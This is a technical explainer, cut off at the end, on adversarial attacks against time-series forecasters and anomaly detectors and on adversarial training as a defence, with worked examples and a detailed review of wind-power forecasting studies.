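# Adversarial training of time-series forecasters and anomaly detectors, and its limits

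## Forecasters, anomaly detectors and how adversarial training works

A forecaster is a model that predicts the next values of a measured quantity from its recent past, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from this week's. An anomaly detector scores how unusual a stretch of the same sort of data is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Power grids, water works, factories and hospitals depend on readings like these, and neural networks now do much of the forecasting and detecting. Someone who can make small, calculated changes to the readings can often make such a network badly wrong while the readings still look ordinary to an engineer. An input altered like this is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, one of the most common defences, developers compute adversarial examples while training the model and train it to give the correct output on them.

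Adversarial training comes from image recognition. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could make a network misclassify a picture. They also tried training on the altered pictures, but each one required a slow optimisation to compute. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the training practical by computing each altered picture from a single gradient. On handwritten digits, it cut their network's error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one optimisation problem and trained against a stronger attack. Their classifier for small colour photographs was 45.8% accurate under attack and 87.3% accurate on clean pictures. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial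 Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, later applied the image attacks to forecasters of household electricity use and Google's share price. They knew of only two earlier works on attacking time-series models, both against classifiers. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, attacked anomaly detectors, including one that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute was using to monitor a satellite. Its developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, which then went offline while they looked for a defence.

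### What a forecaster computes

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, describe the usual way to train a forecaster. The training data come from a long record of T readings. The first L readings are the input window, and the next H readings are the target. The window then slides forward one step to give another pair, and so on to the end of the record. This produces T − L − H + 1 pairs, so 1,000 hourly readings with a 24-hour window and an 8-hour horizon give 969. Each reading can be a single number or a row of numbers, one per sensor. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, usually the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over the pairs.

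Two kinds of network come up again and again. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, works through the window one time step at a time and carries along a list of numbers, the cell state, as a running memory. At each step small sub-networks called gates compute factors between 0 and 1 from the new reading and the previous output. One factor scales down the old memory, another scales how much of the new reading enters it, and another scales how much of the memory passes on to the output. A factor near 1 leaves the memory almost unchanged, so a reading from early in the window can still affect the forecast many steps later. (The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a slimmer relative with fewer gates.)

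A one-dimensional convolutional network (CNN) slides short filters along the time axis and keeps no running memory. On one sensor, a filter of width three multiplies three neighbouring readings by three weights and adds the results. The weights (−1, 0, 1), for instance, give a large output wherever the series climbs steeply. The network has many such filters, with weights fitted to the data. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier layers, so they cover longer stretches of the series.

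The LSTM and the CNN are both chains of smooth or nearly smooth operations, so backpropagation, the procedure that trains them, can also compute how much the loss would change if any single reading rose slightly. These sensitivities for all the readings in the window make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss, whereas a gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient to change the readings so that the loss rises.

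### From forecasts to alarms

Most detectors end by measuring the distance between the data X and the model's version of the data, X̂, and raising an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold τ. This formulation comes from *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (Alves, Pinho and Gouveia, 2026). Detectors differ in how they produce X̂.

An anomaly score can come from a forecaster. *RATFM* (2025), which concerns detection with large pretrained models, scores each reading by the absolute difference between the forecast and the observed value. This approach assumes that anomalies are harder to predict than normal data (*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, 2025). Early examples include LSTM-AD (2015) and the CNN-based DeepANT (2018), both covered in the survey section of *Lightweight Multi-Scale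 Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026). An attacker who tampers with a reading can change scores in two ways, because the detector compares the reading with a forecast and then uses it as input for the next forecasts.

X̂ can also be a reconstruction, typically from an autoencoder, which compresses a window through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. After training on normal data, the autoencoder rebuilds normal windows well and abnormal ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. The great majority of deep-learning detectors work this way, according to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*.

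A classifier trained on labelled data outputs "normal" or "anomaly", or the probability of an anomaly, without computing X̂. It needs training examples of both classes, whereas forecasting and reconstruction detectors usually need only normal data. Labelled anomalies are scarce. In the satellite data that Tariq and colleagues used, 1% of the readings were anomalous.

The threshold often comes from the training scores. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) sets it at their 95th percentile, so one training window in twenty scores above it. If normal data still resembles the training data, a detector that scores one window an hour will raise a false alarm slightly more than once a day. This matters for attacks because the threshold stays fixed while the attacker changes the scores, and many normal windows already score close to it.

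### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary controls part of the training data and so corrupts the model before anyone uses it. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes only the inputs to a finished model at prediction time. Adversarial training is a defence against evasion. Like poisoning, it alters the training data, but the defender makes the changes and pairs the altered inputs with the correct outputs. In practice, an evasion attack can also poison later versions of a model, because an operator who retrains a forecaster every month on the latest record will also train on any tampering that went unnoticed.

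The attacker's knowledge makes a large difference. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs to the model and read its outputs, or has only data of the kind the model trained on. NIST would class the attacker with data as grey-box, between the two, but Mode and Hoque, and Tariq and colleagues, call these attacks black-box. An attacker with only data can still carry out a transfer attack by training a surrogate model as a stand-in for the target, computing the attack on the surrogate, and using the result on the target.

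Tariq and colleagues measured how much weaker an attack becomes when the attacker doesn't know the detector's internals. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalies caught. For one reconstruction detector, a white-box attack lowered F1 from 0.890 to 0.492 by pushing scores above the threshold everywhere, so that the detector flagged everything. An attack computed on a simpler surrogate lowered it to 0.655. For another detector, tested on data from server machines, F1 was 0.999 with no attack, 0.665 with the white-box attack and 0.749 with the surrogate attack. The black-box attacks were therefore weaker but kept most of their effect. However, the experiment made them easier by assuming that the attacker could get suitable data to train the surrogates.

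White-box attacks are unrealistic for many plants, and researchers run them mainly to find the worst case. A worst-case test of a defended system also requires an adaptive attack, meaning a new attack computed against that system using knowledge of its defence.

A forecast can be wrong by any amount and in either direction, whereas a misclassified image is simply wrong. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish untargeted attacks, which make the error as large as possible, from targeted attacks, which steer the forecast towards a curve the attacker chooses. Semi-targeted attacks fall between the two and do as much damage as they can while keeping the forecast within set bounds so that it remains believable. Against an anomaly detector, the attacker either raises a normal window's anomaly score above the threshold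 to cause a false alarm or lowers an anomalous window's score below it so that the detector misses the anomaly.

The perturbation set, S, contains every change the attacker may make. It is almost always a box, meaning that each reading may move up or down by at most ε, the budget, independently of the others. Unlike pixels, sensor readings have no fixed range, so a budget means little without the units. Tariq and colleagues set ε at 0.1 on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Heinrich and colleagues set it at 0.15 on scaled wind speeds, which came to about half a metre per second.

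The box has a flaw specific to time series. With a 24-step window, one reading appears in up to 24 successive windows, and an attack computed window by window may raise the three o'clock reading in one and lower it in the next. This is impossible with a real sensor, because its record holds only one value for three o'clock. Su and colleagues criticize earlier attacks on forecasters in general for this, and find that attacks which respect the constraint are harder to construct. The published damage from window-by-window attacks is therefore what a somewhat stronger attacker could do than a real one who has to keep up the deception hour after hour. The objection does not apply to an attacker who needs only one bad forecast.

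### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The cheapest attack is the one Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. With weights θ, window x, correct output y and loss L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the readings, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The method computes this gradient once, then in a single step moves each reading by the full budget in whichever direction would raise the loss.

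FGSM would be the best possible attack if the loss were a straight slope across the whole box. For a neural network the slope at x describes only the neighbourhood of x. The basic iterative method, BIM, which Alexey Kurakin and colleagues proposed in 2016, therefore takes many small steps of size α and computes the gradient again after each:

x⁰ = x,  xᵏ⁺¹ = clip( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵏ, y)) )

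Here "clip" returns any reading that has strayed outside the range from x − ε to x + ε to the edge of that range. Projected gradient descent, PGD, uses the same update but starts from a random point in the box:

x⁰ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn at random between −ε and ε

One can run PGD from several starting points and keep the most damaging result. Researchers sometimes use the names loosely. Heinrich and colleagues call their attack PGD, but it is BIM by the definitions above because they leave out the random start, which had made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

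In Mode and Hoque's experiments, BIM's extra steps did more damage than FGSM's single step. On the household electricity data, with a budget of 0.2, FGSM raised the root-mean-square error of their CNN by 19.9%, of their LSTM by 12.3% and of their GRU by 11%. BIM, with 200 steps of 0.001 (just enough to reach the edge of the box), raised the same errors by 25.9%, 22.9% and 21.7%. As they enlarged the budget, the damage from BIM kept growing while the damage from FGSM grew little, as one would expect if a single long step goes beyond the region where its gradient is accurate. The attacks also transferred between models, with BIM examples computed on the CNN raising the LSTM's error by 18.7%, compared with 22.9% for examples computed on the LSTM itself.

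All these formulas contain y, which for a forecaster is the future values it is trying to predict. An experimenter can take y from the test data, but a real attacker would not have it yet and would have to push the forecast in a chosen direction or towards a target curve instead. To attack a detector, the attacker replaces the loss with the anomaly score and follows its gradient upwards to cause a false alarm or downwards to make the detector miss an anomaly.

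### The min-max objective and one round of training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the data as recorded. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a change to what gets averaged:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over pairs of input and correct output. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ in the perturbation set that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer part is training, which looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. Heinrich and colleagues use the same objective for wind-power forecasters, with a forecasting loss in place of the classification loss.

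If the inner maximum is small for a window, no change in S can cause a large loss there, whatever method the attacker uses. But the guarantee covers only changes in S, and it requires the true maximum. PGD finds a δ that causes a high loss, but it doesn't prove that no other δ causes a higher one. In experiments on images, not time series, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several examples. The final losses for each example were close together, so they conjectured that other gradient attacks would not find much higher ones.

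One iteration of the training goes like this.

1. Draw a batch of windows, perhaps 32, together with the values that followed each of them.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Start each window at a random point within its budget and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the readings.
3. Move each reading by α in the damaging direction, clip to the budget, and repeat, perhaps ten times.
4. Pair each altered window with its original target, which stays as recorded.
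5. Compute the loss on these pairs, take its gradient with respect to the weights this time, and update the weights once.

The training loop then discards the altered windows and moves to the next batch. Ten attack steps add ten passes through the network to every update, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

Changing the weights in step 5 also changes which δ is worst, so the update might not lower the worst-case loss. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that it follows the right gradient, because the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the maximising δ. Real networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD only approximates the maximising δ, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. Training methods also differ in how they mix clean and adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues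 gave the two equal weight, while Heinrich and colleagues trained on adversarial examples only. The mixture matters because a hardened model, one trained this way, often has a larger clean error, which is its error on unperturbed data.

### A worked example

For a linear forecaster the inner maximum needs no search. The forecast is w·x, each reading times its weight, summed. If every reading can move by ε, reading i can shift the forecast by at most ε times the size of its weight, and all the readings together can shift it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker pushes in whichever direction the forecast already errs. The worst-case squared loss is therefore

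(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)²

which is a special case of a formula that Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, state for general budgets. Suppose the last three readings were 10, 9 and 8, the next value turns out to be 9.5, and the budget is 0.5. Here are two candidate sets of weights.

| Weights | Clean forecast | Clean error | ‖w‖₁ | Worst window | Forecast under attack | Error under attack |
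|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 9.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | (9.5, 8.5, 7.5) | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| (2, −1.5, 0.4) | 9.7 | 0.2 | 3.9 | (10.5, 8.5, 8.5) | 11.65 | 2.15 |

Both models have a squared loss of 0.04 on clean data. Under attack, the first model's loss rises to 0.49 and the second's to about 4.62, so adversarial training selects the first. The second model relies on large weights with opposite signs, whose contributions offset each other. The attacker disrupts this cancellation by moving the first and second readings in opposite directions.

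The added term makes the objective resemble the Lasso, a standard regression method that penalises the sum of absolute weights. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost indistinguishable solutions on a dataset of diabetes patients. Like the Lasso, adversarial training tends to put the weight on a few inputs. For the single window above, the best possible weights are (0.95, 0, 0), with a worst-case error of 0.475. A large enough budget pushes every weight to zero, so the forecast no longer depends on the readings. For this window that happens at a budget of 10, which would let the attacker reduce the largest reading to zero.

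Longer input windows help the attacker. If a forecast adds up 100 readings with a weight of 0.1 each, random errors of up to 0.5 per reading mostly cancel and shift the forecast by about 0.3. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.5 can shift it by 5. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples mainly by this effect, which is also why training on random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training. In their control experiments, networks trained on noisy digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits.

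### Fresh and stored examples

The procedure above computes each adversarial example from the current weights and uses it for one update. Goodfellow and colleagues already did this, and so do Heinrich and colleagues. It takes less compute to generate the examples once, on an earlier model, and add them to the training data. The objective then no longer contains a maximum, and the method becomes ordinary training on a larger, fixed dataset.

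The linear example shows how training on stored examples can fail. Suppose the earlier model had the weights (2, −1.5, 0.4), so that the stored example is the window (10.5, 8.5, 8.5) with target 9.5. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) forecast exactly 9.5 on it, yet a fresh attack still produces an error of 0.7. The weights (9, −0.5, −9.5) forecast 9.5 on both the clean window and the stored one, so training on those two windows would not change them. A fresh attack can move this forecast from 9.5 to 19. A real training set constrains the weights much more tightly than two windows do, but each stored example constrains the model at only one point in the box, not at the other corners.

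(Those last weights also trip up FGSM and BIM. Where a forecast is exactly right, the gradient of the squared error is zero, so both attacks stay at the clean window and find nothing. PGD's random start gets past this. It is a small instance of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead the attacker although damaging inputs exist.)

Stored examples can still be useful against an attacker who works from a similar earlier model. Florian Tramèr and colleagues trained image classifiers on examples computed on other networks to defend against transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues objected that PGD, run directly on such a classifier, reliably finds new adversarial examples. They also found that even networks trained on fresh FGSM examples with a large budget overfitted to the narrow range of changes FGSM makes and had no robustness to PGD.

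### The labelling problem for detectors

Step 4 of the training procedure relies on knowing the correct output for a tampered window. For a forecaster, that output is whatever happened next, which the record contains. Falsified wind readings don't change how much power the turbines went on to produce. A classifier with labelled data has nearly the same advantage, since a recorded fault remains a fault after someone has slightly altered the readings.

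A detector trained only on normal data has no ready-made correct answer for tampered inputs. An attacker may disguise an anomaly as normal, but the training set contains no anomalies from which to build such examples. An attacker may also tamper with a normal window, in which case the correct label depends on the detector's purpose. If it monitors bearing wear, it should still classify a slightly falsified reading from a healthy machine as normal. If it looks for sabotage, it should flag that reading, and adding tampered windows to the normal training data would teach it to accept them.

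An autoencoder's anomaly score is the gap between its input and output. If it is trained to reproduce tampered windows, this gap shrinks towards zero as the network improves, and the detector stops flagging that kind of tampering. Training it to output the clean original is better, because a successful network then removes the tampering and leaves a gap of about the same size. However, that gap is at most ε per reading and may well fall below the threshold. Detectors built on forecast error are in a better position because their forecaster can train on tampered windows with the true next value as the target, but how large a residual should count as an attack remains an open question for them too.

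One solution is to create the missing anomalies artificially. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) did this for detectors that inspect images. The method severely distorts normal pictures by cutting, pasting, rotating and scrambling them, then discards any that a separate model still classifies as normal. Adversarial training can then use attacks in both directions, raising the anomaly score of normal pictures and lowering that of the artificial anomalies. Detection under attack improved by 26.1% over earlier methods, measured by how reliably the detector ranks anomalies above normal pictures. Whether this works for sensor data depends on how well the anomalies can be invented. A scrambled photograph of a circuit board is plainly defective, but inventing faults for a pump or a heart monitor requires knowing what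 they look like in the readings, and the detector will have trained only on those guesses.

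## Wind power: an LSTM and a CNN hardened with the same attack

Forecasters do not have the labelling problem, because the record contains the correct output for every tampered window. Heinrich and colleagues could therefore use the min-max training loop on wind-power forecasters unchanged. They hardened two very different models with the same attack and budget, then attacked both with goals that the training had not covered.

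Wind power met about 20% of Germany's gross electricity consumption in 2021, and grid operators need to forecast it to keep the system stable and costs down. The forecasts depend on weather data, much of it from public sources, so an attacker may be able to tamper with the inputs without entering the operator's systems. Someone who could manipulate the forecast might trade on the error or try to destabilise the grid.

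### The two models and the budget

The smaller model forecasts the output of one wind farm for the next eight hours. One LSTM processes the last 12 hours of measured power. A second LSTM starts from the resulting memory and uses the predicted wind speed for each coming hour to produce the forecast one hour at a time. Each LSTM has a single layer of 32 neurons. Heinrich's group trained a separate model for each of ten Australian wind farms on data from January 2012 to June 2013 and tested it on the following six months.

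The larger model forecasts wind power for all of Germany from weather maps. Each map is a 100 by 85 grid of predicted wind speeds, with cells 10 kilometres on a side. The model is a ResNet-34, a 34-layer CNN originally built for photographs. It takes in five successive hourly maps and outputs the power for the last of those hours, so an eight-hour forecast requires eight runs. This model also had eight copies, each with about five months of training data and a three-month test period.

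The attacks changed only the wind speeds, which make up eight inputs per forecast for the LSTM and 42,500 inputs for each forecast hour for the CNN. The budget of 0.15, about half a metre per second, came from the power curve of the Enercon E-115, a common turbine in Germany. A real change in wind speed of that size should never alter the turbine's output by more than 10% of its rated power. Any forecaster that uses wind speed has to react to falsified wind speeds, and a reaction of up to 10% of capacity is physically reasonable, but a much larger one is a fault in the model.

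The attacks also treated each window separately, which Su and colleagues object to in general. Their objection is weaker here because the inputs are weather forecasts, not sensor readings, and a weather service may well revise its forecast for a given hour between runs.

### Three goals for the attacker

An untargeted attack is the inner maximum of the min-max objective and makes the forecast as wrong as it can. The attacker has no control over how wrong that is, and a forecast of full output on a calm day would draw attention. A targeted attack instead minimises the distance between the forecast f(x + δ) and a curve y* of the attacker's choosing:

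min over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y*)

Heinrich and colleagues tried four such curves: rising output, falling output, constant output and a zigzag. The zigzag tested how arbitrarily an attacker could shape the forecast, though it served no realistic purpose.

A semi-targeted attack maximises the error while keeping every forecast value between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. PGD has no direct way to enforce bounds on the output, so the attack subtracts a penalty from the loss:

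L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · L[a,b](f(x + δ))

Here L[a,b] measures how far the forecast lies outside the band, and λ is 1,000. Because λ is so large, the attack mostly moves the forecast into the band and enlarges the error once it is there. The four bands were the four quarters of the range from zero to full capacity.

Every attack took 100 steps of size 0.003, and doubling the number of steps did not make the attacks more successful. As a weak baseline, the researchers also drew random noise 100 times and kept the most damaging draw. Adversarial training used fresh examples from the untargeted attack only. With 100 attack steps per update, this takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as ordinary training.

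### Scoring an attack on a forecast

For a classifier, one can count how often the attack succeeds. A forecast can miss the attacker's target by a wide margin and still be useless to the grid operator, so Heinrich and colleagues score the two kinds of harm separately. The Performance Robustness Score (PRS) compares a model's root-mean-square error (RMSE) under attack with its own clean RMSE:

PRS = min( exp(1 − RMSE under attack / clean RMSE), 1 )

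A score of 1 means that the attack did no damage. If the attack doubles the error, the score is exp(−1), or 0.37. The Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) measures how far the attack moved the forecast towards the target:

DRS = min( exp(1 − distance to target before / distance to target after), 1 )

An attack that halves the distance also scores 0.37. For semi-targeted attacks, the distance is how far the forecast lies outside the band. The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) combines the two:

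TARS = (1 + β²) · PRS · DRS / (β² · PRS + DRS)

With β = 1 this is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low. A larger β gives more weight to the DRS. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses adapted versions of all three scores outside forecasting.

For the hardened CNN, the average RMSE was 6.22% of installed capacity on clean data and 7.77% under the untargeted attack. The ratio of these averages is 1.249, which gives a PRS of exp(1 − 1.249) = 0.78. The published PRS is 0.82 because the experimenters scored each test window and then averaged the scores, rather than scoring the average errors.

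| Model | Training | Clean RMSE (% of capacity) | RMSE under untargeted PGD | Published PRS | PRS from the average RMSEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | ordinary | 12.90 | 15.30 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | adversarial | 13.24 | 14.99 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CNN | ordinary | 5.24 | 46.18 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| CNN | adversarial | 6.22 | 7.77 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The gap can be in either direction. A window with a very small clean error has a huge ratio under attack and pulls the average down, while a few windows that were badly forecast anyway are enough to lift the ordinary CNN's score from almost nothing to 0.05. Random noise left the ordinary CNN's average error very slightly lower than before (5.22%), yet the PRS was 0.93 because scores are capped at 1, so windows that improved could not make up for windows that got worse.

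Since the PRS divides by each model's own clean error, it is also kinder to a model that was inaccurate to begin with. The ordinary LSTM's PRS of 0.79 looks close to the hardened CNN's 0.82, but the LSTM is wrong by 15.30% of capacity under attack and the CNN by 7.77%. (A single farm is harder to forecast than a country, where local errors partly cancel.)

### What the training changed

The attack raised the unhardened CNN's error by 41 percentage points, far more than the 10 points that a real change in wind speed of half a metre per second could explain. It raised the unhardened LSTM's error by only 2.4 points, well below that limit. After hardening, the attack added about the same amount of error to both models, 1.55 points for the CNN and 1.75 for the LSTM.

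The LSTM's response to larger attacks also looked physically sensible. In one example, the forecast didn't closely follow the attacker's curve until the budget reached 3.0, or about 10 metres per second. By then the falsified wind speeds had much the same shape as the false forecast, meaning the attacker had to feed the model rising wind speeds to make it predict rising power.

The goals left out of the training are a harder test. These are the TARS values, where 1 is fully robust:

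| Attacker's goal | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, hardened | CNN, ordinary | CNN, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast within 0–25% of capacity | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Within 25–50% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Within 50–75% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Within 75–100% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Rising curve | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Falling curve | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
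| Constant curve | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Zigzag | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

An attacker could make the ordinary CNN forecast almost any curve, including the zigzag. After hardening, no goal scored below 0.46, and at least three-quarters of the test windows scored above 0.55 for each of the four target curves. The attack still succeeded on some individual windows.

It isn't surprising that robustness carried over to these goals, because all of the attacks search the same box of allowed changes. Training against the worst error should also protect against attacks with these other goals, provided that the training attack finds that error.

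The untargeted attack is designed only to maximize error, so it should do more damage than any other attack with the same budget and produce the lowest PRS. Against the hardened CNN, it produced a PRS of 0.82, but seven of the eight targeted and semi-targeted attacks produced lower scores, down to 0.61 for the attack that pushed the forecast into the top quarter of the range. The published 7.77% is therefore not the worst case within the budget. A PRS of 0.61 corresponds very roughly to an error of 9% of capacity, which is still far below 46%, so the hardening helped, but less than the published figure suggests.

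The likely reason is that the untargeted attack starts from the clean window and pushes the forecast further in the direction it already errs. If the forecast is slightly too low on a day with little wind, the attack pushes it towards zero, which adds little error, although pushing it upwards could have added far more. The LSTMs showed no such reversal. Running the attack once in each direction and keeping the result with the larger error would give a better estimate, and would probably improve training too.

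The ordinary CNN's 0.10 for the lowest band in the table probably reflects how the score is calculated rather than any robustness. Its DRS there was 0.59, against 0.18 or less for the other bands. A forecast that already lies inside the band before the attack gets a DRS of 1, since the attack can't bring it any closer. German wind output is often below a quarter of capacity, so many windows probably got a DRS of 1 because their forecasts were already in the lowest band.

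### The price on clean data

Hardening raised the CNN's clean error from 5.24% to 6.22% of capacity, an increase of nearly a fifth. The LSTM's rose about 3%, from 12.90% to 13.24%. Heinrich and colleagues call both losses slight and point to similar trade-offs in image classification. As the linear example in the previous section shows, such a loss occurs because the training shrinks the weights that an attacker could exploit, and some of those weights were helping the forecast.

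Hardening increases the forecast error in every quiet hour and reduces it only during an attack. If only the average error matters, the hardened CNN is worth using when attacks take up more than about 2.5% of the time, or nine days a year, because its error is 0.98 points higher in each quiet hour and 38.4 points lower in each hour under attack. The hardened LSTM loses 0.34 points in quiet hours and gains only 0.31 under attack, so it would have to be under attack more than half the time to be worth using. This calculation ignores that one enormous error can do more harm than many small ones, which strengthens the case for the CNN but hardly helps the LSTM, whose errors under attack were never enormous.

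### Number of inputs or type of network?

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the CNN was so fragile because it has so many inputs. The linear arithmetic in the previous section supports this explanation, since calculated changes add up over many inputs while random ones mostly cancel. The test results also fit it. Random noise affected the two ordinary models about equally (a PRS of 0.96 for the LSTM and 0.93 for the CNN), whereas the calculated attack hardly affected the LSTM and severely degraded the CNN's performance.

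But the two models differ in almost every other way. The LSTM is a shallow network, while the CNN has 34 layers. The farm LSTMs had 16.5 months of training data and the national CNNs about five. They forecast different quantities in different countries. Perhaps most important, the attacker could alter every input to the CNN but only some of the LSTM's. The LSTM also takes in 12 hours of measured power, which the attacker could not change and which limits how far an attack can move the forecast.

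Studies that compare different networks on the same data give a little evidence about whether design matters. BIM degraded Mode and Hoque's CNN, LSTM and GRU, which all forecast the same household's electricity use, by amounts within a few percentage points of one another. *FEMUS-Nowcast* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimated the output of solar panels from photographs of the sky, each made up of 12,288 numbers. On sunny days, FGSM with a budget of 0.02 multiplied the RMSE of two CNNs by about five and eight, and that of a plain neural network by sixteen. Convolution therefore doesn't explain the vulnerability. With this many inputs all three designs failed, though the size of the damage varied by a factor of three.

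The number of inputs seems the better explanation, but nobody has tested this by, for example, giving the German CNN much coarser maps or giving an LSTM the wind speeds from thousands of grid cells. The question matters in practice because real regional forecasters also use maps of pressure, temperature and humidity, which give an attacker more numbers to change. Heinrich and colleagues suggest forecasting individual farms and scaling the results up to the region, but they leave open whether this would be as accurate as using maps. The hardened CNN kept all 42,500 inputs yet lost most of its fragility, so a large input makes a model easy to attack only if training lets the model rely on thousands of small weights.

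### Other budgets and outside attackers

Heinrich's group hardened and tested both models at a single perturbation limit, so we don't know how the hardened CNN would perform at a limit of 0.3, or one metre per second. Ordinary errors in wind forecasts are often that large, so an attack of that size would probably go undetected.

They also tried only one black-box attack, random noise, which is weak evidence of what a capable outsider could do. The German weather maps and national power data are public, so anyone could download them, train a surrogate on the same data as the target, and use it to compute a transfer attack.

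Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionally constrained adversarial attack and defense in wind power forecasting*, ran that kind of test on an LSTM for a single Chinese wind turbine. Their attack adds momentum to the usual iterations, so each step follows a running total of past gradients, and alters only the 60 most influential input values. It can push the forecast up or down. With inputs scaled to between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.2, the upward attack raised the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) from 12.02% to 57.91%. The same attack computed on a surrogate raised it to 51.63%, but the surrogate differed from the target by only one extra layer, which made the transfer easy.

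They then hardened the forecaster at a budget of 0.2, once for each direction. MAPE on clean data rose to 13.63% and 13.70%. Hardening reduced the damage from white-box attacks, but the hardened models had larger errors than the undefended one under surrogate attacks with small budgets, at 0.01 in both directions and at 0.05 downwards. Part of this is due to their higher error on clean data. Under the downward surrogate attack at 0.01, the undefended model's error was 13.08%, lower than the hardened model's error with no attack. But at 0.05 the undefended model's error was 17.57%, well above the hardened model's clean error, so the loss of clean accuracy can't explain that result. Training at one large budget had left the model vulnerable to smaller perturbations made with a different network.

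Min and colleagues prefer a denoising autoencoder, a network that tries to reconstruct the clean window from the tampered one before the forecaster uses it. It raised the error on clean data by at most half a point and beat adversarial training in every comparison. But adversarial training protected better than an autoencoder in *Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines*, which concerns predicting breakdowns rather than power.

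Solar forecasting has produced the most favourable results. *Research on adversarial attack and defense of photovoltaic power prediction* (Zhou, 2025) proposes adversarial training against FGSM. Tusher and colleagues mixed FGSM and PGD images into a fifth of their training data. On sunny days, their hardened model's RMSE under FGSM was 0.43 kilowatts, compared with 3.28 without hardening, and its error on clean data barely changed. Its error also stayed low under two iterative attacks not used in training, at 0.54 and 0.47.

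These results are doubtful for three reasons. On cloudy days, the hardened model forecast better under FGSM (2.86) than on untouched images (3.05). FGSM is meant to make forecasts worse, so the experimenters most likely computed the altered images on another model and reused them. PGD also did less damage than FGSM throughout, and its images stayed closer to the originals, which suggests that its steps didn't use the full perturbation budget. The pseudocode also builds the altered training images from the test set. Unless this is a notation error, the model trained on the same days it was tested on.

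The same doubt about reused attacks applies to the autoencoders, and the published results are enough to confirm it. In *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses*, Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on white-box attacks of gradually increasing strength. At a budget of 0.21, it cut the forecaster's MAPE from 49.05% to 18.68% under a white-box attack, but only from 33.82% to 24.42% under a surrogate attack. With the autoencoder in place, the surrogate attack therefore did more damage than the white-box attack, though it was much weaker against the undefended forecaster. An attacker who knows the whole system can also use the surrogate attack, so the true white-box error is at least 24.42%, and an attack computed through the autoencoder and the forecaster together could well push it higher.

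## Household electricity and hard-disk life: LSTMs trained on anticipated attacks

Heinrich's group computed new adversarial examples at every training update. Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024), computed theirs once, on the undefended model, at the budgets they expected an attacker to use. They used these examples to harden two LSTMs, one that forecasts household electricity use and one that predicts the remaining life of hard disks, and also tried a defence that perturbs gradients during training. They report that their best defence cut the error under attack by 72.41% on the electricity data and 94.81% on the disk data. Both figures were calculated from the hardened models' error on clean data, which makes the electricity figure too high. The published errors under attack are also doubtful, because the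 team probably tested the hardened models on attacks computed on the undefended model.

### The two forecasters

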